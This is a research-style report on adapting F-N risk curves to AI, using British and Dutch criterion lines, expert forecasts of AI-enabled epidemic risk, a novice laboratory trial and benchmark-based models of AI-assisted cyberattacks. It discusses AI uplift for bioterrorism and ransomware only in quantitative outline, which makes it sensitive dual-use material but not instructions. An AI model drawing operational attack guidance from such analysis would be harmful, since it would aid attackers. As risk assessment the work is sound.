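# Capability-conditional and time-indexed risk curves for rapidly advancing AI

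## Frequency-severity curves and the assumption of a constant hazard

A frequency-severity curve shows how often per year accidents of at least a given size are likely to happen. When size is measured in deaths, engineers call it an F-N curve, where F is the yearly frequency and N is the number of people killed. Regulators in several countries use F-N curves to judge chemical plants and dams against a fixed limit, the criterion line, drawn on the same axes. If a site's curve rises above that line, the operator has to reduce the risk or justify leaving it as it is.

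Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow the method. If they can estimate how often AI would contribute to a deadly epidemic or a very costly cyberattack, they can compare that estimate with the risk limits for other dangerous industries. But the hazards in those industries are mostly constant. A chlorine tank with the same contents and the same neighbours is about as dangerous next year as this year, so one yearly frequency describes it well enough. AI systems change with every model generation, and the number of people using them changes too. A frequency that fits this year's systems may therefore be badly wrong over the period when people would want to rely on it.

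Some researchers therefore estimate a separate F-N curve for each level of AI capability, called a capability-conditional curve. Others estimate one for each date, month or period of deployment, called a time-indexed curve.

### Building and reading the curve

An analyst lists accident scenarios and estimates how many times a year each is expected to happen and how many people it would kill. The height of the curve at N is the total frequency of all scenarios that would kill N or more people, as Evans and Høj set out in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (2023).

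An invented plant has three accident scenarios. A leak kills 2 people once in 1,000 years, a fire kills 20 once in 10,000 years, and an explosion kills 200 once in 100,000 years. All three kill at least one person, so the curve starts at 0.00111 a year and stays there up to N = 2. From 3 to 20 deaths, only the fire and the explosion count, and the height is 0.00011. From 21 to 200 it is 0.00001, and beyond 200 it is zero. The result is a staircase that can never rise. Its height at 20 is the frequency of accidents with *20 or more* deaths, though people new to these graphs often misread it as the frequency of accidents with exactly 20.

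Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary axes, the explosion's frequency would be too close to zero to see, since it is a hundredth of the leak's.

Where accidents are common enough, one can count them instead of modelling them. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a research report for the British safety regulator, does this for rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019. Thirty-seven of them killed one person, five killed ten or more, and the worst killed 49. Dividing by the 53 years gives 1.53 accidents a year with at least one death and 0.094 a year, or about one every eleven years, with at least ten.

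To combine several sites, analysts add their curves vertically. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues did this in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* for the country's dike rings, the areas that flood defences enclose. They called the sum a first approximation because it assumes that floods in different places never coincide. But the 1953 flood opened roughly 140 breaches across about ten of today's dike rings. A vertical sum counts such a disaster as about ten smaller ones, so it overestimates the frequency of moderate death tolls and underestimates the frequency of the largest.

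### The general criterion line

Most criterion lines share one formula, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook on risk, gives in this form:

F(N) = C / N^α

C is the height of the line at N = 1, which is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log F = log C − α log N, so the limit is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Some regulators also end the line at a set death toll or probability.

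With α = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same at every point on the line, which is why engineers call it risk-neutral. With α = 2, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls this line risk-averse and traces it to the public's dislike of large disasters. For example, a single explosion that kills 1,000 people may concern the public more than 1,000 separate road deaths. By Høj's calculation, α = 2 amounts to counting each death in a 100-death accident as heavily as 100 deaths that occur one at a time.

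The curve passes the test only if it stays on or below the line at every value of N. Some statisticians reject this rule because it can give inconsistent results.

### The British and Dutch limits

The British limit comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. It proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex next to housing.

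HSE based that number on a judgment about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not on a theory of acceptable risk. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Comparing an AI risk with the British limit therefore applies the limit well beyond the uses HSE supports.

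The British limit is a single point, so extending it to other death tolls requires choosing a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major-hazard sites, used a slope of −1. Fifty deaths times one in 5,000 is 0.01, so the line is F(N) = 0.01/N.

The Dutch limit for one establishment is 10⁻³/N² a year, a line with α = 2. According to Jonkman and colleagues, the government first developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to every site under the European directive on major accidents. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), South Holland's policy rule on permits for hazardous sites, gives the same line as three points: 10⁻⁵ a year for ten or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for a hundred or more and 10⁻⁹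 for a thousand or more.

| Deaths, at least | British line, 0.01/N (per year) | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² (per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

The invented plant meets the British limit but not the Dutch one. Its curve is below the British line everywhere, by a factor of at least 4.5, but it is 44 times as high as the Dutch line at 20 deaths and 400 times as high at 200 deaths. In *Risk Criteria*, a paper from a risk consultancy, Lewis (2007) found that regulators' upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and thought the Dutch limit was so restrictive that its merits were doubtful. Anyone who compares AI with "the industrial limit" therefore has to say which country's limit they mean.

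The two numbers also differ in legal force. The Dutch line is an "orientation value", which officials must weigh but which is not a hard limit. If a site already exceeds it, Provincie Zuid-Holland does not insist that the risk be brought below the line, provided the operator uses the best available techniques. The province aims only to keep the risk from growing. National policy has also moved away from F-N curves. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for municipalities and provinces, explains that an evaluation found the curves poorly matched to how administrators and citizens think about risk. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the emergency services, says the calculated curve is no longer compulsory under the new Environment Act. Authorities must still take account of the yearly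 chance that ten or more people die, and they may ask for the calculation. Provincie Zuid-Holland still does so in most cases.

Risk estimates for rare industrial accidents can differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the analyst's judgement and choice of model. Jonkman and colleagues report that the Dutch government responded by prescribing a single model for everyone, so the curves compared with the Dutch line all come from one known procedure. No such procedure exists for AI, which matters for any attempt to apply the line there.

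The other is a count of sites. Dutch engineers proposed a ceiling on risk for the whole country and then worked out what share of it each site could have. In TU Delft's version of that calculation the constant is

C = (100β / (k√A))²

where A is the number of independent sites, β reflects how voluntary and beneficial the activity is, and k measures aversion to large accidents. Putting in β = 0.03, k = 3 and A = 1,000 reproduces the official 10⁻³. If the country had 4,000 such sites instead of 1,000, the same national ceiling would leave each of them a C of only 0.00025. On this reading a limit per site is fair only for as long as the number of sites stays roughly what it was when somebody fixed the limit.

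### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The British limit of "one in 5,000 a year" does not specify a date. Its users assume that the frequency is about the same in every relevant year, which statisticians call a stationary hazard. Regulators know that risks change, and HSE expects periodic reviews to account for changes such as new knowledge about a risk or new techniques for reducing it. Reviews are a sensible response to slow change. How well they handle fast change depends on how far the hazard moves between reviews, and calculating that requires two further quantities.

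The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that an event happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. An F-N curve gives a hazard rate for every number of deaths, N. For example, its height at N = 50 is the hazard rate for events that kill at least 50 people. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. If the rate is constant, H is the rate times the length of the period.

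We can convert H into a probability by dividing the period into many short slices of length Δt. The chance of no event in one slice is 1 − λΔt, and the chance of no event in the whole period is the product of these terms, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one event is therefore 1 − e^(−H). This is almost equal to H when H is small, so people often treat the two as the same, but the gap widens as H grows because H is an expected number of events and can exceed one, while a probability cannot.

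If an event has a constant yearly frequency of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of events over ten years is H = 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. If the frequency instead doubles each year, from 0.001 in the first year to 0.512 in the tenth, the expected number is H = 1.023, and the chance of at least one is 64%.

| End of year | Chance so far, constant frequency | Frequency that year, if it doubles | Chance so far, if it doubles |
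|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.004 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.016 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.064 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.512 | 64% |

The doubling is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. In the table, there is still a 97% chance at the end of year five that no event has occurred, and an observer with a clean five-year record would have little reason to suspect that the next five years carry more than thirty times the cumulative hazard of the first five. Half of the ten-year total falls in the final year. At the original rate, the same total would have taken more than a thousand years to accumulate.

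Real hazards also change over time, and some decline. Evans found that fatal collisions, derailments and overruns on British railways fell by about 7.4% a year per train-kilometre over the 53-year record. The mean number of deaths per accident, 3.96, showed no significant trend, so the frequency-severity curve moved down but kept its shape. Evans estimates 0.174 fatal accidents a year for 2019, while the average over the full record is 1.53. Using that average for 2019 would overstate the frequency almost ninefold. If the mix of large and small accidents also stayed the same, an accident with ten or more deaths would be expected about once in ninety years at the 2019 rate, rather than the once in eleven years implied by the average.

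Using only recent years fails in a different way. The network had no accident of this kind from 2008 to 2019, so an estimate based on those twelve years would be zero. *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data* (Evans) compares estimates from recent data with estimates from the long-term trend, and prefers the trend for train accidents. Fitting such a trend requires decades of accident data. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and we hope there will never be one for the worst of them, so estimates of how the hazard changes over time have to come from other sources.

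The railway figures also separate the danger per unit of activity from exposure, the amount of activity, which a yearly frequency combines. In 2019 the estimate was 0.289 accidents per billion train-kilometres, and trains ran 0.603 billion kilometres, which gives the 0.174 accidents per year above. Traffic had grown by about a third since the late 1960s, but the danger per kilometre fell by more than enough to offset that growth, so the yearly frequency dropped. When a technology is spreading quickly, exposure can easily grow enough to raise the yearly frequency even as the danger per unit of activity falls.

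Whether periodic review is good enough depends on how fast the hazard changes. At the railway's rate of improvement, an estimate is off by about a third after five years, and it errs on the safe side because the hazard has fallen. If the hazard doubles every year, the estimate is too low by a factor of 32 after five years.

### Indexing a curve by capability or by date

If a single frequency is not enough, the curve needs a label stating the conditions under which it holds. A capability-conditional curve is labelled with a level of AI capability, c, and F(N given c) is the yearly frequency of events with at least N deaths in a world where systems of level c are in use. A time-indexed curve is labelled with a date, t. Evans's railway estimate for 2019 is time-indexed in this sense.

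One formula connects the two:

F(N at t) = the sum over c of P(level c in use at t) × F(N given c)

The frequency for a given date is the average of the frequencies at each capability level, weighted by the chance that each level is in use on that date. Suppose events of a given size have a frequency of 0.1% a year with today's systems and would have a frequency of 0.5% a year with the next level, which has a 40% chance of being in use by the target date. The frequency for that date is then 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.26% a year.

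The dated figure of 0.26% is an average that reflects present uncertainty about whether the true frequency on the target date will be 0.1% or 0.5%. It changes whenever forecasts of AI progress change. If the chance of the next level being in use rises from 40% to 80%, the dated figure rises to 0.42%, although nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous either level is. The two conditional figures don't change, but a conditional curve alone gives no yearly frequency for 2028 or any other year.

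The formula works only if the levels don't overlap and together cover every case. To avoid overlap, "level in use" has to mean the highest level in use. The second requirement is easy to break by leaving out an unlikely high level. If the example also includes a 5% chance that development skips ahead to a third level with a frequency of 5% a year, and the chance of staying at today's level falls by 5 percentage points, the total becomes 0.055% + 0.2% + 0.25%, or about 0.5%. An analyst who left out the third level because it will probably not arrive by the target date would miss about half the risk.

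Adding such averages up over several years and converting the total to a probability overstates the risk. Suppose a slow world, where the cumulative hazard over a decade is 0.02, and a fast world, where it is 2, are equally likely. The average cumulative hazard is 1.01, for which 1 − e^(−H) gives 64%. The correct method is to calculate the probability in each world first, 2% and 86%, and then average them, which gives 44%. The two methods nearly agree when the cumulative hazards are small, but not in the fast-growth cases that motivate the analysis.

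The formula also treats F(N given c) as fixed for a given capability level, but it may change over time. Defences improve, attackers learn to use tools they already have, and the same system can go from a few thousand users to hundreds of millions. TU Delft illustrates the effect of wider use with a car model in which each car has a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 of these cars on the road, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. With 10 million, it is 100. A curve for a capability level therefore has to specify how widely people use the systems and what protections are in place, or include a date.

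## Epidemic risk estimated by AI performance in virology

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They asked both groups how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, reached certain capabilities.

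### Estimates from experts and superforecasters

The median expert put the epidemic risk for the year at 0.3%, with no assumption about AI. The median rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026. This was one of thirteen capability conditions, and some of the others produced similar increases. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

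| Assumption about AI | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| Matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% | 5 |
| Enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The last row assumes that AI companies keep their strongest models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. It also assumes that major economies require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Experts thought these measures would remove about 90% of the increase. At the same AI capability, the estimated frequency differs by a factor of three depending on whether the safeguards are in place.

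The test result raised the estimate slightly more than the influenza condition did, which is odd. A test score matters only because of what it implies people can do with the AI, and it would be an extreme case if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus. The gap is small, and a high score might also mean that AI helps trained biologists. But many respondents seem to have taken a good score as a sign that AI would be very useful in a real laboratory.

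Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For the institute's follow-up survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people nearly the same question about 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more. Those two values differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold increase from better AI.

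### One point at several capability levels

For each of several AI capability levels, the survey gives one point on the frequency-severity (F-N) curve, at N = 100,000 deaths. The estimated frequency is 0.003 a year under the baseline and 0.015 a year if AI matches the virologists. The survey contains no estimate for epidemics that kill 1,000 people or 10 million.

Extending the risk curve beyond 100,000 deaths requires assuming a slope, and the results depend heavily on which one is chosen. Suppose epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths have a frequency of 1.5% a year. If the frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, epidemics with at least 10 million deaths have a frequency of about 1 in 6,700 a year. If it falls a hundredfold each time, their frequency is about 1 in 670,000 a year. Any comparison with industrial limits must therefore either use the 100,000-death threshold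 or depend on an assumed slope.

The condition concerns a test result in early 2026, but the forecast is for an epidemic in 2028. Someone who learns that AI did very well in early 2026 will also expect stronger systems two years later, and may raise the estimate for that reason. So the extra 1.2 percentage points include whatever else respondents thought would be true of a world where AI had advanced that fast, not just the harm from one model that passes one test.

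### AI had already met the condition

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent AI model, describes a full set of 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Human experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only questions, probably in part because several of the listed answers can be correct at once. The report treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge and warns that it does not measure the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

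Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare the two, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

This called the 0.3% baseline into question, because a forecast for a given date averages over the capability levels AI might have reached by then. Few respondents expected AI to match the virologists by early 2026, so their baseline mostly described the risk if it had not. Even if that risk were zero, a 0.3% baseline would imply at most a 20% chance of the condition being met. This is only a rough check, because group medians don't have to average exactly. Now that the condition has been met, the respondents'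 figures imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028.

The institute began the follow-up survey in August 2025, a month after publishing the o3 result, yet the median was 0.3%. The follow-up question was even slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different compositions, and some of the second group may not have known about o3. Still, a fivefold increase in risk should have raised the second median at least somewhat. Forecasters may have been slow to apply the earlier estimate, or that estimate may have given too much weight to a test score. Deciding which explanation is right requires an account of how a better score would lead to more epidemics.

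### Righetti's model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates epidemic risk by splitting it into six factors. The model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. It excludes state programmes and weapons such as anthrax.

The first factor is the number of people at each of three levels of education: doctorates in laboratory biology, bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else considered. The second is the share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the third allows for those who would be caught or stopped anyway. Together these give the number of capable people. The fourth factor is the share of them who would try in a given year, and the fifth is the chance that an attempt turns into an epidemic:

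yearly probability ≈ capable people × share who try × chance of an epidemic

Multiplying by the sixth factor, the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off, gives the expected deaths per year. Righetti drew the inputs from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts, and ran simulations to account for the uncertainty in them. The results are medians of those simulations, so multiplying the inputs' central estimates reproduces them only approximately.

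The risk estimate depends on two thresholds for AI performance. AI crosses the first if a randomized trial shows that it enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and the second if an expert panel finds that it helps produce satisfactory attack plans. If AI crosses both and nobody adds safeguards, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

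With AI help, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the yearly probability of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. Righetti gives an attempt a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so a yearly risk of 0.15% without AI help implies about one attempt every 130 years, or a yearly rate of one attempt per 12 million capable people. With AI help there would be an attempt every 20 years, but the yearly rate would fall to one per 20 million capable people.

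That rate of attempts is very hard to check because bioterrorist attacks have been so rare. Most of the increase disappears if the people whom AI makes capable have almost no interest in killing anyone, but the increase could be larger than Righetti's central estimate if a few of them have been held back only by lack of skill. The published 90% intervals are accordingly wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it.

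Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively. These estimates are reassuring about the arithmetic, but they are weak independent confirmation because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model. Righetti is also an author of the 2025 survey, so the two studies shouldn't count as separate lines of evidence.

Unlike the survey, the model provides enough information to sketch a risk curve. Its 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If this range describes how deaths vary across possible outbreaks, 95% of outbreaks kill at least 100,000 people and 5% kill at least 10 million.

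| Deaths, at least | Yearly frequency without AI help | Yearly frequency with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.14% | 0.95% |
| 10 million | 0.0075% | 0.05% |

Every point on the curve rises by the same factor, so the curve keeps its shape, because AI changes how many people could attack and how many try, while the assumptions about the outbreak stay fixed. Righetti also considers a case in which AI helps people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic. In that case, expected deaths reach 50,000 a year, and there is less reason to think the curve would keep its shape.

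### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Righetti's first threshold has the advantage of being testable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial close to the one needed to test it. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

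The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with AI to those without runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Assuming a 6.6% success rate without AI, the top of that interval implies 17.3% with AI, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. The trial did not find the ten-point gain in Righetti's threshold, but a gain of that size is just within the interval.

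Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nonetheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

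AI helped novices much more on computer-based tests than in laboratory experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Answering questions and completing experiments evidently require different skills. Novices may not notice when the AI is wrong or know what to ask next, and some laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

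Hong and colleagues' result is also tied to a date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project between SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked at one core task that began with a planning step on a computer. The original records had 56 people in the AI group getting a key part of this step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan. Twelve of these 29 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

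The people with workable plans may have been more able to begin with, so better advice might not have brought the others to the same level. But bad advice from the AI was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger effect. Even then, the results would not translate directly into a number of successful attackers, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it separated steps that a real attacker would have to combine.

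### How forecasters revised their estimates

In the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the trial's results before they were known. They mostly overestimated the novices' success. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. The samples are small, but knowing the subject does not seem to have helped the forecasters much.

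Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small given the large forecasting error, but it makes sense if respondents thought novices using AI accounted for only a small part of the total risk. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and the trial provides little evidence about accidents by trained staff.

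Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk given different possible results from a 2026 repeat of the trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These estimates are also conditional on capability, with capability measured by success in a laboratory instead of a test score. Respondents expected little change, predicting success rates of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

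The forecasters' risk estimate rises much more slowly than Righetti's. They added 0.4 percentage points for a 20-point gain in novice success, while Righetti's model adds about 0.85 for a ten-point gain. The conditions differ because Righetti also assumes help with planning an attack, and because making influenza virus is harder than the trial's core tasks. But the two approaches also clearly differ on how many additional attacks would follow if more people became capable, and a laboratory trial cannot settle which is right.

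### Test scores as an index of risk

The two surveys gave similar risk estimates for similar levels of novice success, although their headline numbers differ more. The first panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the second put it at 1.3% if half the novices in a trial completed the core tasks. But the first panel also put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. AI did match them, and a few months later about 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, a result for which the second panel put the risk at 0.2% to 0.3%. By the forecasters' own estimates, the test score overstated the risk at least fivefold as a guide to what novices could do in mid-2025.

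This supports a point that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* made in 2024, that nobody had shown in detail how access to biological information through AI raises the risk along the whole chain from plan to attack. The paper's conclusion that the models of the time added little beyond the internet is now too old to rely on, but the gap it described has only partly closed. Righetti has since modeled the chain, and Hong and colleagues have measured part of one step. SecureBio, whose benchmarks include the virology test, still described the relation between scores and real-world risk as an open question in its *2025 in Review*.

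The score is defensible as an early warning. AI has to know the right answer before it can pass it on, and better models can correct the sort of mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. If laboratory success follows test performance by a year or two, an estimate of 1.5% for 2028 could still be about right. The score may also be more informative about trained biologists, whom the trial did not include. Tests are also practical to run on every new model, whereas the laboratory trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended, when the models it used were no longer the newest.

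However, a single pass mark makes poor use of that advantage. o3 met the condition in April 2025, and so has every stronger model since. The survey's 1.5% estimate therefore applies to every system from o3 to the best of late 2026, although they are unlikely to be equally dangerous. An index meant to track a changing hazard needs additional, higher levels, preferably based on what people manage to do with the AI.

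The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), replaces a human panel with regularly updated forecasts by four leading AI models. The forecasts cover human-caused epidemics and several other harms, at different dates and levels of severity. The models also forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, six months ahead. They estimate how the risks would change if that score were higher or lower than expected, rather than if AI reached a fixed pass mark. In September 2026, their estimate of the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when they assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts. This factor cannot be compared with the fivefold increase for epidemics, because it concerns an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

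Regular updates keep the condition from going out of date, but they make forecasts from different months harder to compare. "Higher than expected" describes a different level of capability each time, so a reader also needs the actual index score. The severity levels in these forecasts mix deaths with illness and economic damage, so a curve built from them is not strictly an F-N curve. One threshold, for instance, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. AI models have matched the accuracy of superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, but that is limited evidence of how well they forecast events so rare that there are hardly any outcomes to check against.

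## Cyberattack losses estimated by benchmark score

Cyberattacks are much more common than engineered epidemics, so an estimate of what AI adds to them can start from real cases. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars from each type of attack, and how that loss changes with an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking skill. The models use tasks of increasing difficulty instead of the single pass mark in the virology forecasts, so they can give a higher estimate for a very strong system than for a strong one.

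In the simplest scenario, an amateur gets into a company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. In the most sophisticated, a state agency steals weapon designs from a defence contractor. The scenarios in between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, denial-of-service attacks that overload a company's systems, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

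Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that risk rises in most of the nine scenarios is therefore partly a result of this selection, and it provides little evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

### The four factors

Each model has the same basic form:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

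The most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small companies. Criminal groups of about ten people exploit a flaw in an internet-facing system to break into firms with $10 million to $50 million in revenue. They copy each firm's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. That makes 128 successful attacks and a loss of about $102 million a year.

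These inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten groups by assuming that there are 200 criminal teams of the right size. They estimated that 40% of these teams go after companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. Their 90% range is 1 to 40 groups. The 200 attempts a year are a compromise between three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400.

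The attack's chance of success is estimated by splitting it into nine steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. A group that has found a vulnerable company has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running its malicious code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights and a 65% chance of spreading to enough other machines. The other five steps have chances of 80% to 90%. Multiplying all nine gives an overall chance of success of 6.4%.

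### From a test score to a chance of success

AI enters through a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. At its root is the AI's benchmark score, B. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success at each step can all change with B. For the steps, the calculation is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

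where sᵢ means that step i succeeds. The term P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B) is the chance of succeeding at step i for an attacker who has completed the previous step and has an AI with score B. In principle each step should depend on all the earlier ones. But a failed step ends the attack in these models, so an attacker who has completed step i − 1 must have completed everything before it too.

The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank them. On both benchmarks, B is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve. Murray and colleagues assume that the AI also solves every easier task and mostly fails on harder ones.

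Real systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues was for OpenAI's o3, which solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the fourteen easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would take the sum past 113, so Murray and colleagues treated o3 as a system that solves the fourteen easiest tasks. o3 had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. The risk estimate at this level is therefore for a hypothetical system that may be more or less useful to a criminal than o3 was.

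Some factors also have little to do with either benchmark. The estimated chance that a victim pays the ransom depends on the Cybench score, on the reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although several scenarios depend on it.

### Nine experts and a language model

Someone has to estimate how benchmark scores translate into numbers of attackers or dollars of damage. For the small-company ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made fifty estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led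 by superforecasters and made all the estimates again.

The experts' answers were uneven. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every capability level.

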